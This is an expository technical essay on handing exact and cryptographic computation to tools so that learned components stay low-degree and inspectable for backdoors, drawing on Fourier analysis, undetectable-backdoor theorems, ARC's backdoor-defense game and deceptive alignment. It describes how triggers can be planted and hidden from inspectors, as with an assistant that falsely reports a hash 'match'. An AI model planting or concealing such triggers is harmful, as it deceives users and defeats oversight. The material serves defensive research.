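# Delegating exact and cryptographic computation to external tools so that learned components stay simple

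## What it means to hand exact computation to tools

A hybrid design is an AI system that divides its work between a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training, and tools, which are conventional programs outside it. In most current systems the learned component is a language model, a neural network that extends a text by one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tools include calculators, databases and code interpreters. Engineers adopted this division because language models make arithmetic mistakes and have no access to facts newer than their training data. The division could also help with safety, because if conventional programs do all the work that has to be exactly right, the learned component might be simple enough for people to check that it contains nothing hidden.

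Suppose a user has downloaded an installer and asks an assistant whether the file matches the SHA-256 value on the project's website. SHA-256 is a hash function that maps an input of practically any length to a short, random-looking string of 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies the function and lists the two properties this check relies on. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a string to a file that produces it.

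The model first has to work out what the user wants. This takes judgment because people phrase the request in many ways ("is this the real one?", "did my download get corrupted?") and no fixed rule covers them all. Next the model writes a call, a short piece of text that names the hashing tool and gives the file's location and the published value. Choosing the tool also takes judgment, but the model must copy the value's 64 characters exactly, since one wrong character makes an intact file fail. The system then pauses the model and runs the program, which does the exact work of hashing the file, comparing the two strings and returning one bit that indicates whether they match. Finally, the model tells the user the result and may suggest downloading the file again. It uses judgment for the wording and advice, but must report the result accurately.

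Exact computation is any task where one wrong bit in the input or the working makes the answer wrong. Hashing is an extreme case. The program splits the file into 512-bit blocks and puts each block through 64 rounds of mixing, starting from the previous block's result. A one-megabyte file takes just over a million sequential rounds, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. Language models have failed at much smaller tasks. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o could both explain correctly how to compare two decimals, yet both put 9.11 above 9.9. The example shows that a model can explain a procedure correctly and still fail to execute it, but two models' errors are far too little evidence for Zhang's claim that this is a permanent limit of the architecture.

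The tool interface is everything that passes between the learned component and the tool: the choice to call, the arguments, any code the model sends and the result that comes back. In the file check, the learned component both calls the program and reports the result to the user. It could call the program properly, receive "no match" and tell the user "match". A correct program therefore doesn't guarantee that the user gets a correct answer, which is why the safety argument concentrates on the model.

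The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Exact tasks need many input features to interact at once.
2. Judgment mostly does not. It can weigh features one at a time, or a few together.
3. So once tools do the exact tasks, designers can restrict the learned component to a simple class of functions and keep most of its usefulness.
4. Within a simple class, inspectors can find rare-input behaviour.

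Rare-input behaviour appears on such a small share of inputs that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. It can arise by accident, but if someone planted it, it is called a backdoor, and the input that sets it off is called the trigger. For example, an assistant might report "match" for any file whenever the request contains a particular 20-character phrase.

Each step in the argument needs its own evidence. We can settle mathematically whether hashing requires many interacting inputs, but we have to measure trained models to find out whether reading a customer's complaint does. We also need experiments to determine how useful a model remains under the restriction. Finally, the argument assumes that the tool interface doesn't restore the capability that the restriction removed, since a simple model with access to a hashing program might use it to recognise a trigger.

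### Counting interactions

A standard measure of how many inputs interact in a function is its degree. If each input bit is written as +1 or −1, every function of the bits equals exactly one polynomial whose terms are each a number times a product of different bits. The workshop notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove this and define the function's degree as the number of bits in the largest product that appears. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) applies the same definition in work on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

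A weighted vote such as 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ has degree 1 because no term multiplies two bits together. Each bit raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount, whatever the other bits are. The parity of three bits, which records whether the number of −1s is even or odd, is the product x₁x₂x₃. It has degree 3, and the effect of each bit depends on the other two.

Only the running total has degree 1. If the system instead announces the winner of a vote among three equal voters, the polynomial is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 3. So a model whose internal score is a plain weighted sum can still have a high-degree final decision.

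SHA-256 uses both the parity and the majority of three bits. These functions are simple on their own, but each round feeds its output to the next, and every such layer can triple the polynomial degree until it reaches the number of input bits.

Degree depends only on the largest product, however small its coefficient, so two other measures usually accompany it. One is Fourier concentration, the property that low-degree terms account for almost all of a function's average squared value. The calculation squares each term's coefficient and adds up the squares for each degree. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) calls the resulting list a degree profile and treats it as a rough gauge of complexity. The other measure is sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to a given input that change the output.

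| Function (yes-or-no output) | Degree | Share of average squared value at degree 0 or 1 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three bits | 3 | 75% | 0 if all three agree, otherwise 2 |
| Parity of three bits | 3 | 0% | 3 on every input |
| Match with one fixed 256-bit value | 256 | 100%, to more than 70 decimal places | 256 at the match, 1 for values one bit away, 0 elsewhere |

The file check ends by testing whether 256 bits match a fixed value, and a backdoor trigger has the same form. A function that always returns "no" agrees with this test on every input but one, so the two are practically identical when averaged over all inputs. Their degrees, however, are 0 and 256, which is as far apart as the degrees of two functions of 256 bits can be. Evidence that a model has good Fourier concentration is therefore much weaker, for finding backdoors, than proof that it has low degree.

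Degree also depends on what counts as an input. Detecting the word "checksum" at a known position in the user's request has degree 64 if the inputs are raw characters at eight bits each, because 64 fixed bits must match. The same test has degree 1 if the inputs are features that record which words are present. Language models work from tokens rather than characters, because a conventional program called a tokeniser has already done the exact string matching. So the claim that judgment needs few interacting features depends on which features are meant. If a deep network had to build those features first, building them may have required the many interactions that the judgment itself avoids.

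### Three senses of "simple"

People may call a model simple because it has few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because its network is shallow (few layers of calculation between input and output), or because the function it computes has low degree. These meanings are easy to confuse, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for the others.

A model's size and depth don't determine the degree of the function it computes. A single artificial neuron that adds up 101 equal votes and outputs the winner has only one layer and about a hundred parameters, but it computes a function of degree 101. A weighted total over a million features has degree 1, even though it uses a million parameters.

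The number of layers in a language model, its depth, limits what it can compute in one forward pass, the single run from input to output that produces a token. That limit does not apply to a model that writes out its working, because the model reads its earlier tokens back in and can spread a long calculation over many passes. Zhang cites a proof by Li and colleagues that a transformer of fixed depth, which can solve only a limited class of problems in one pass, can solve anything a Boolean circuit of size T can solve if it may write T intermediate steps.

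The last step of the argument requires "simple" to mean low-degree, because a function of degree d that is not zero everywhere must be non-zero on at least a 1/2ᵈ fraction of its inputs. Having few parameters or few layers does not give a comparable guarantee.

### Where the idea comes from

This division of labour predates the safety argument for it. In an early version from the company AI21 Labs, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a neural network, called a router, that sends each request to one of several modules. A module could be a large language model, a smaller specialised one, or a conventional program such as a calculator or currency converter. For a word problem, the router extracts the numbers and the operation, and the calculator computes the answer. After training only on one-digit numbers, the system added numbers of up to nine digits without error,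 while GPT-3 on its own had dropped to 9% accuracy at five digits.

When a calculator did the arithmetic, the only remaining mistakes were that the model passed it a wrong number or a wrong operation. Such mistakes could be common. A version trained on numerals solved only 16% of problems that spelled the numbers out as words. Karpas and colleagues took no firm position on which computations should go to tools and which should stay in the model. They listed interpretability as a benefit because a tool call provides a reason for the answer ("because the calculator said so"), which is the closest their list comes to verification.

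AI21 had used templates to teach its system to call tools. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta instead let a model discover where tools help. They had a 6.7-billion-parameter model insert candidate calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict by a set margin. They then trained the model on the text with those calls in place. In use, the model writes until it produces a marker showing that a result should come next. The system then pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. The file check follows the same loop.

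This procedure removes nothing from the model. Schick and colleagues wanted it to keep its general language ability, and it could still attempt a sum with the tools switched off. Access to a calculator doesn't make a learned component simpler unless the designers also remove or forbid the capacity that the calculator replaces. Two of Toolformer's five tools, a question-answering system and a translator, were also neural networks. Delegating to those moves learned behaviour to another component and leaves inspectors with just as much of it to check. The safety argument therefore has to count only conventional programs as tools.

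Language models now use full programming environments as well as calculators. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) survey systems such as Claude Code and Codex, in which the model writes programs and the surrounding software runs them, stores intermediate results and feeds errors back. They value code partly because people and programs can inspect it. This makes it easier to examine what passes between the model and its tools, though the network that writes the code remains as hard to examine as before.

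Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, calls a deliberately slimmed-down learned component a "cognitive core". In an October 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that training on internet text gives a network both knowledge and general procedures for solving problems. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep the procedures, so that the model looks up facts when it needs them. He guesses that about a billion parameters might be enough, compared with roughly a trillion in leading models at the time. He argues for this on grounds of generalisation and efficiency, not verification. In his view, people memorise badly and so have to look for patterns, while models rely on what they remember and do worse when a task departs from it.

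One of Karpathy's examples is still relevant to verification. A model trained on the hash of some text can recite that random-looking string after one or two passes. In an earlier remark, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2024, Karpathy noted that models can recite the SHA hashes of common numbers. They recall these hashes from the training data rather than computing them. But a network that can store an arbitrary string after one or two passes can presumably store a trigger just as quickly. Less memory would help an inspector a little, although a billion parameters can still easily store a 20-character phrase.

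The forum post *A Technique of Pure Reason*, which appeared a few weeks before Karpathy gave the idea its name, claims a safety benefit. A model that must fetch its facts leaves a readable record of what it fetches, and it can't easily fake that record because it needs the facts to do the task. The benefit comes from watching the interface, so it would hold even if the network were impossible to analyse.

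People disagree about whether a cognitive core can exist. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while a Gemma model with 3 billion scores about 65%. Yet he doubts that reasoning can be cleanly separated from facts. People learn techniques from concrete cases, and a model without the cases may lose the techniques too. Broad concepts such as "animal" or "pet" may also need a large network to hold them. These are good reasons to doubt that a core can be small, but weaker reasons to doubt that it can be low-degree, since a weighted sum over a million features can hold a great deal of knowledge and still have degree 1.

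## What mathematics says a low-degree model can and cannot hide

If two functions of degree at most d differ on any input, they differ on at least 1 in 2ᵈ of all inputs. This theorem is the firmest part of the safety argument for hybrid designs, because it means enough random tests will expose any hidden behaviour in a low-degree model. But the theorem has conditions, and the way language models choose words violates at least one of them.

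### The Fourier expansion and the 1/2ᵈ bound

The polynomial that defines a function's degree is called its Fourier expansion. For a function f of n bits, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* writes it as:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · χ_S(x)

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ subsets S of the bits, and χ_S(x) is the parity of the bits in S, written as their product. The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over all inputs, so for a yes-or-no function with values +1 and −1 it measures agreement with that parity. A coefficient of 1 means the two agree on every input, and 0 means they agree on exactly half. The squared coefficients add up to the average of f(x)², which is 1 for a yes-or-no function, so each square is that term's share of the total, usually called its weight. In the three-bit majority vote, for example, each of the four terms has weight 1/4.

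The bound follows from the fact that any polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere is non-zero on at least 1/2ᵈ of its inputs. *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019) states this as a version of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma and leaves the proof, by induction on the number of bits, as an exercise. The induction splits the polynomial by its last bit into q·xₙ + r, where neither q nor r contains xₙ and q has degree at most d − 1. Setting xₙ to +1 leaves r + q, and setting it to −1 leaves r − q.

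- Suppose neither of these is zero everywhere. Each has degree at most d and one bit fewer, so each is non-zero on at least 1/2ᵈ of its half of the inputs, and the share for the whole is at least 1/2ᵈ too.
- Suppose one of them is zero everywhere. Then the other equals 2q or −2q, which has degree at most d − 1. It is non-zero on at least 2/2ᵈ of its half, which is 1/2ᵈ of the whole.

The difference between two functions of degree at most d also has degree at most d, so the lemma applies to it. The bound is tight, because a function that is nonzero only when d particular bits take particular values is nonzero on exactly 1/2ᵈ of inputs.

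A tester who draws inputs uniformly at random therefore has at least a 1/2ᵈ chance of finding a difference with each test. Finding one with 99% probability takes about 4,700 tests at degree 10, 4.8 million at degree 20 and 5 billion at degree 30. At a thousand tests a second, that takes about five seconds at degree 10, 80 minutes at degree 20, 57 days at degree 30 and 160 years at degree 40.

The file-checking assistant reports "match" whenever the request contains a secret 20-character phrase. If the phrase must appear at a fixed position, it fixes 160 bits, and a model needs degree at least 160 to react to it and nothing else. A model of degree 10 could still react to the phrase, but only if it also misbehaved on at least one input in 1,024. Testers need a way to recognise misbehaviour, such as comparing the model with a trusted low-degree function or checking a fixed rule like "never report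 a match for this damaged file".

### Parity, hashing and equality

Parity is the clearest example of a task that a low-degree model cannot do. The parity of n bits has all its Fourier weight on one term of degree n, so any yes-or-no function of lower degree agrees with it on exactly half of all inputs, no better than guessing.

Hash functions spread their weight across terms of every degree. Cryptographers design them so that each output bit looks like a random function of the input, although nobody has proved that SHA-256 achieves this. In a random function of n input bits, each coefficient is an average of 2ⁿ random signs, so its square is about 1/2ⁿ whatever the degree of the term. With 32 input bits, only 41,449 of the roughly 4.3 billion terms have degree 4 or less, and together they carry about 41,449/2³² of the weight, or 0.001%. A yes-or-no function of degree 4 can therefore match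 a typical hash bit on at most about 50.2% of inputs.

Knowing the low-degree terms exactly would not be enough to reconstruct such a function either. *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a random yes-or-no function almost certainly has the same terms up to degree d as some other yes-or-no function, provided d is below half the number of bits by a fixed proportion. For 32 bits, the paper's formula covers every degree up to 10.

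An equality test, which outputs 1 when the input matches a fixed string a and 0 otherwise, is a product of n factors of the form (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2. Multiplying them out gives a polynomial of full degree n with 2ⁿ terms, all with coefficients of size 1/2ⁿ. At the matching input, every term is positive and they add up to 1. At any other input, half the terms are positive and half are negative, so they cancel to 0.

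| Yes-or-no function of 32 bits | Fourier coefficients | Weight at degree 4 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | One coefficient of 1, at degree 32 | 0% |
| One hash output bit, treated as random | About 4.3 billion, typically about 1/65,536 in size | About 0.001% |
| Equality with a fixed string | Constant term just under 1 in size, all others 1/2³¹ | All but about a billionth |

Fourier concentration therefore excludes parity and hashing, but not equality tests or most backdoor triggers. Changing a yes-or-no function on a share δ of its inputs moves at most 4δ of its Fourier weight to higher degrees. A model with 99.9% of its measured weight in low-degree terms could still contain a backdoor that fires on one input in 4,000. Only an exact limit on degree rules out parity, hashing and equality tests. Statistical sampling cannot establish such a limit for an arbitrary network, so the designers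 would have to build it into the architecture.

### Where the guarantee stops

An exact limit on degree severely restricts a model that answers yes or no. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved that a yes-or-no function of degree d depends on at most d·2ᵈ⁻¹ of its input bits, however many it receives. *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* contains the steps for a bound twice as large. The influence of a bit is the share of inputs on which flipping it changes the output. By a lemma, any bit that matters has influence at least 1/2ᵈ. The influences add up to the weighted average degree of the function's terms, which can't exceed d. So at most d·2ᵈ bits can matter.

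The Nisan–Szegedy bound limits a yes-or-no model of degree 10 to using at most 5,120 bits of its input, or 640 characters. A thousand-word complaint contains about 48,000 bits, so the model would have to ignore almost 90% of it. The bound does not apply to models that output numerical scores, such as weighted sums. Designers who want a useful low-degree model will therefore want it to produce scores, which another step must then turn into a decision.

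Choosing an answer from a model's scores can undo the guarantee that low degree provides. Suppose a model's score for "match" is the number of bits on which the input agrees with a stored 160-bit phrase, and its score for "no match" is always 159.5. Both scores have degree at most 1. If the system picks the answer with the higher score, it says "match" only when all 160 bits agree, so the decision is an exact equality test of degree 160. Language models select tokens in a similar way. The last layer scores every token, and the system either takes the highest-scoring one or draws at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. With random drawing, "match" in this example would have a 62% chance on the stored phrase and a 38% chance on an input that differs by one bit. Multiplying both scores by 20 changes those chances to more than 99.99% and less than 0.01%. Repeating the choice for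 every token can raise the degree further.

Inspectors can learn more by examining the scores before the model uses them to make a choice. A degree-1 score on 160 bits has 161 coefficients, so 161 well-chosen inputs reveal all of them, and the signs of the coefficients give the input that makes the score largest. But finding the input that maximises a degree-2 score includes the max-cut problem from graph theory as a special case, and computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm exists for that problem.

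A limit on each output may not limit what many outputs can do together. In 2000 Oded Goldreich proposed a function in which every output bit depends on only a few input bits, chosen according to a fixed pattern. In one well-studied version, each output bit depends on five input bits and so has degree at most 5. He conjectured that, for suitable patterns, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the whole output to the input. Any single output bit still obeys the 1/2ᵈ bound, but if the conjecture holds, a designer can't exclude cryptography from a model with many outputs by limiting the degree of each one.

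The main practical difficulty is that the bound treats every input bit as a fair coin flip. Suppose each input bit records whether a particular word is present, and a backdoor of degree 4 reacts when four particular words appear together. If each word appeared independently in half of requests, 72 tests would find the backdoor with 99% probability. If each word instead appears independently in 1% of requests, all four appear together once in 100 million requests, and testers need about 460 million tests for the same probability. For independent bits that take each value with probability at least p, the guaranteed share falls from 1/2ᵈ to pᵈ.

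Correlated inputs remove the guarantee completely. The function x₁ − x₂ has degree 1 and is zero whenever the two features agree. If they agree in all but one request in a billion, a degree-1 model can behave differently on only that request. The theorem does hold if testers draw uniform inputs, regardless of what users send. But uniform inputs are mostly gibberish, for which nobody has specified the right answer, and two models that give different outputs on gibberish may both be harmless.

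### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

Without a limit on degree, an attacker who controls training can do much more than hide a phrase. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. To anyone without the key, the model looks normal. The paper's two main theorems differ in how much the bank can see.

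In the first, the bank can only query the model. Assuming secure digital signatures exist, the company can add such a backdoor to any model, and no efficient tester can find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree. But if both models took bits as input and had degree 10, the 1/2ᵈ bound implies that a few thousand random queries would find a disagreement. A backdoor of this kind therefore needs high degree, and an architecture with an exact low limit on degree would exclude it. Reading the weights may also be enough, since an inspector could look for the part of the network that checks signatures, as Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models*.

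In the second theorem, the bank can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The theorem covers random Fourier features, a method in which a single layer of cosine units with random weights feeds a trained weighted sum. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient inspector can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, provided that continuous learning with errors is hard. That problem is at least as hard as certain lattice problems whose hardness cryptographers already rely on. They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative totals), assuming that nobody can efficiently solve the sparse PCA problem, which is to detect a faint pattern along a hidden direction in random data.

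These networks are about as shallow as neural networks get, but a single cosine unit can have close to the maximum possible degree. On inputs of ±1, the cosine of a weighted sum expands into products of bits, and the largest products generally include all or nearly all of the bits.

Later work has extended the result to deeper networks, but with stronger assumptions or different definitions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers deep networks in general. It assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that two with the same behaviour cannot be told apart. Its version for language models also assumes a way to conceal messages inside ordinary text. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan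 and colleagues, 2026) notes that candidate constructions for this kind of obfuscation exist but remain far too slow to use.

Choudhary and colleagues rely on sparse PCA alone, without obfuscation. Their theorem covers pre-trained image classifiers with many layers, including vision transformers, provided the classifier separates its top answer from the others by a sufficient margin. In tests on the CIFAR-10 image set, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Across all their tests, three published detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0. The attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a customer with a good benchmark might notice.

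Both extensions compare the backdoored network with a clean network that has been visibly altered in the same way, by scrambling in one case and by adding random noise to the weights in the other. An inspector who expected untouched weights could see that somebody had interfered, but could not tell whether the interference concealed anything. The original 2022 theorem does not have this limitation, but it applies to a much narrower type of model. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the original version with ordinary numerical software, which suggests that the attack needs no specialised tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored and clean models, though this is weaker evidence than the proof.

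Retraining does not reliably remove these backdoors. The 2022 paper proves that its signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened theirs in some configurations but not others. All these theorems assume a deliberate attacker with cryptographic skill, so they do not show that ordinary training would produce anything so well concealed.

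### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An inspector who can't tell whether a model contains a backdoor might still notice when an input sets it off. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one such defence, which adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who knows the defence can make larger changes.

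The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley, studied the general problem as a game. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, defines a version in which both players know the class of functions the model comes from.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
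3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which must disagree with the original on the trigger and may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The trigger must be drawn at random in the second step. If the attacker could choose it, the two functions could swap roles, and the defender could do no better than guess.

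When computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant multiple of ε times the VC dimension, or one half, whichever is larger. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch. The defender samples a few of the suspect function's answers, fits a function from the class to them, repeats this several times and takes a vote. A small sample will usually miss a rare backdoor, so the vote reproduces the original function. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function on the current input, the defender reports a backdoor.

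A class of functions can have a low VC dimension even when every function in it has full degree. One example is the class of all equality tests on n bits, which has VC dimension 1. A defender in this game almost always wins against this class by rejecting any input that the function accepts, since a random input would rarely match. For functions of exact degree d and uniform inputs, the attacker has no legal move once ε is below 1/2ᵈ.

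The game also gives a guarantee for thresholded polynomials, which the 1/2ᵈ bound does not cover. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from random examples, then an efficient defender exists for that class, provided the backdoor is rare enough. Linear programming can learn thresholded polynomials of any fixed degree, including thresholded weighted sums. So although a degree-1 score followed by a threshold can contain an exact equality test, a defender can still detect a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives.

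The class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is about as expressive as neural networks, is at the other extreme. Assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, an attacker can change such a circuit's output on a single input, and no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given that input.

Decision trees lie between these cases. A tree reads one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep the leaf is. Each extra bit read on the way to a given leaf halves the share of inputs that reach it, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches a leaf more than 30 bits deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf, so the defender can detect a trigger by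 the depth of the leaf it reaches. This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, because they use the way the function computed its answer instead of comparing the answer with a relearned one.

Researchers don't yet know how far mechanistic defences extend. Watching every gate in a logical formula and flagging unusual combinations of inputs can fail. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, yet each possible combination at each gate occurs with probability at least 1/8 on a random input, so none is unusual. It is also unknown whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, even though such circuits are shallow in a mathematical sense.

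ARC was interested in AI systems that behave well in training and badly when they detect that training is over, which researchers call deceptive alignment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges a weakness in the analogy: such a system would choose when to misbehave through its own reasoning rather than at random, and relearning the model from its answers might reproduce the same problem. The VC theorem is reassuring in theory, because the VC dimension of a neural network is roughly its number of parameters and ordinary training should remove any misbehaviour too common for the theorem to cover. ARC still doubts that the voting defence would work against deceptive alignment.

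### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also skip detection and rebuild the function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this works if the correct answers, not the suspect model, are close to a Fourier-heavy function, meaning one whose nonzero Fourier coefficients are all at least some threshold τ in size. Every yes-or-no function of degree d qualifies with τ = 2/2ᵈ.

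The method uses the suspect model only to identify which terms matter. A model that is almost always right has coefficients close to the true ones, and the theorem's accuracy condition limits each gap to τ/3. In the suspect model, terms that belong in the function therefore have coefficients of at least 2τ/3 in size, while all other terms have coefficients of at most τ/3. A standard search procedure, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, queries the model and lists every term above a cut-off between those values. Except with negligible probability, the list is the same whatever the attacker did. The defender then discards the suspect model and estimates the coefficients of the listed terms from fresh, trustworthy examples.

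The 1/2ᵈ bound requires the learned component itself to have low degree, which is hard to guarantee for a trained network. Here the safety argument only requires the task to be simple, however complicated the attacker makes the network. If delegation leaves the learned component only low-degree judgments to make, a defender could extract a clean copy without understanding the network.

The accuracy condition is demanding, however. For yes-or-no answers, the suspect model may be wrong on at most a share (τ/12)² of inputs. At degree 3 that is one in 2,304, but at degree 10 it is one in about 38 million, and few judgment tasks have answers that clear-cut. The advantage over starting again also holds only at certain degrees. When the degree is about the logarithm of the number of input bits, n, removal takes polynomial time, while the usual method for learning from examples alone takes roughly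 n to the power log n steps, or around 10³⁰ for a thousand bits.

For tasks whose answers are numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues offer a less demanding method that cleans one answer at a time and needs no trustworthy examples. Suppose the correct answer is close to a polynomial of degree d in n real-valued inputs. To get a clean answer for one input, the defender picks d + 1 random points on a line through it, reads the suspect model's outputs there, fits a curve and extends it to that input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of a few corrupted points. Each point is individually a typical random input, so the attacker can't corrupt many of them without ruining the model's accuracy. The method avoids the weakness of adding noise, which samples only near the suspicious input, where an attacker can corrupt everything. It also protects inputs that the attacker has chosen,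 unlike ARC's game. However, with 1,000 inputs and degree 1, the suspect model has to be 20,000 times more accurate than the answer the defender wants, and this factor grows steeply with degree.

Both methods need inputs drawn from a known, uniform distribution. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because for arbitrary distributions querying a model gives a learner no real advantage over random examples. The answers also need structure. For a random function, the answer on one input carries no information about any other, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that removing a backdoor then takes about as many examples as learning the function from scratch. If a hash function behaves as cryptographers intend, a bit of its output is equally uninformative about other inputs. Moving hashing to a conventional program would therefore make this kind of repair possible for the network's remaining tasks,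 even if the network stayed too complicated to inspect.

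## What mathematics says a simple model gains from a tool

Moving hashing into a conventional program also gives the network a hash function it can call. A model of degree 4 can match a typical hash bit on barely more than half of inputs, but with a hashing tool it can match every bit on every input. It only has to copy the input into a call and copy the result out, and a copied bit has degree 1. Whether a guarantee about the model still holds for the system around it depends on how far this gain extends.

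### Guessing the output of a hash

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a proof that a tool strictly enlarges what a language model can produce. They compare the outputs that have at least a minimum probability ε with and without the tool. Without this minimum, almost any text would count as something the model can produce, because language models give almost every text some tiny probability.

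The proof uses a random oracle, an idealised hash function. It is a black box that answers each new input with m random bits and repeats that answer whenever the input recurs. Suppose a problem's solution includes the oracle's answer for some input. A model with access to the oracle gets the answer in one call, while a model without access cannot compute it and must guess all m bits, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For 256 bits that is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Whatever minimum probability of producing the solution we set, we can choose m large enough that the model meets it with the tool but not without the tool.

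Lin and Xu's proof shows that a tool adds outputs, but not that it never removes any. They claim that the model loses nothing because it could always ignore the tool, but this argument shows only that every output keeps a probability above zero, whereas the theorem is about outputs with probability above ε. A model that calls the tool in half its attempts has less probability left for plain-text solutions, so one that had a probability of 10% might drop to 5% and fall below ε. In their experiments, the model without tools solved a few problems that the model with tools missed.

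The idealisation is a bigger weakness. Lin and Xu describe the random oracle as a stand-in for functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published algorithm. A model could work through its 64 rounds in writing for a short message, and the figure of 2⁻ᵐ would then not apply. That figure is roughly right only for a model that must answer immediately and whose answer bits all have low degree.

### Running out of tokens

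In their other argument, Lin and Xu let the model write out its working but limit the total number of tokens in the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. A program that checks ten million numbers in a loop takes a few dozen tokens, but written working takes at least one token for each number. Whatever the limit, the written working for a large enough problem will exceed it, while the program still fits.

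The theorem as printed fixes the problem size before the budget, which can't be right, because a big enough budget would fit the written working for any fixed problem. The theorem works if the size is chosen after the budget, as it is in the proof, but it also requires the data to be short or already stored where the tool can reach them. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which can be solved with one line of code that calls a library function. But the equations have a million coefficients, which use up the same budget if they arrive in the prompt or the model types them into the call.

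Hashing shows why this argument matters more in practice than the random oracle does. Suppose a model needs 200 tokens to write out one round of SHA-256. Hashing a short message then takes 12,800 tokens, which easily fits in a modern model's context. If the model gets each token right 99.99% of the time, it has about a 28% chance of getting the whole hash right. A one-megabyte file takes about 200 million tokens, and the model would need an error rate of at most about one in 300 million tokens to have an even chance of hashing it correctly. A tool call takes perhaps a hundred tokens for either the message or the file.

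Neither argument requires a sophisticated model. Any component that can write the tool call gets the hash, including one that designers have kept simple.

### Degrees multiply

When one step's output becomes the next step's input, their degrees can multiply. If the later step multiplies at most d inputs together, and each input is a polynomial of degree at most e in the original bits, then each product has degree at most d × e. Five successive rounds of degree 2 can therefore reach degree 2⁵, or 32.

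The parity of 32 bits reaches this limit. The XOR of two bits is their parity, which has degree 2. The first round XORs the 32 bits in pairs, the next XORs the 16 results in pairs, and so on.

| After round | Values left | Degree of each in the original bits | Smallest share of inputs on which a non-zero function of this degree can be non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
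| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1 in 256 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion |

Each of the 31 XORs is a function of two bits, so an inspector can check it completely with four tests. Eight such rounds, with AND in place of XOR, are enough to test whether 160 bits match a stored 20-character phrase.

Degrees don't always grow this way. XORing x₁x₂ with x₂ gives back x₁, because the square of a bit is 1. Combining steps of degree 1 never gives a higher degree, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. But language models choose a token after every pass, and that choice can have a much higher degree even when the scores have degree 1.

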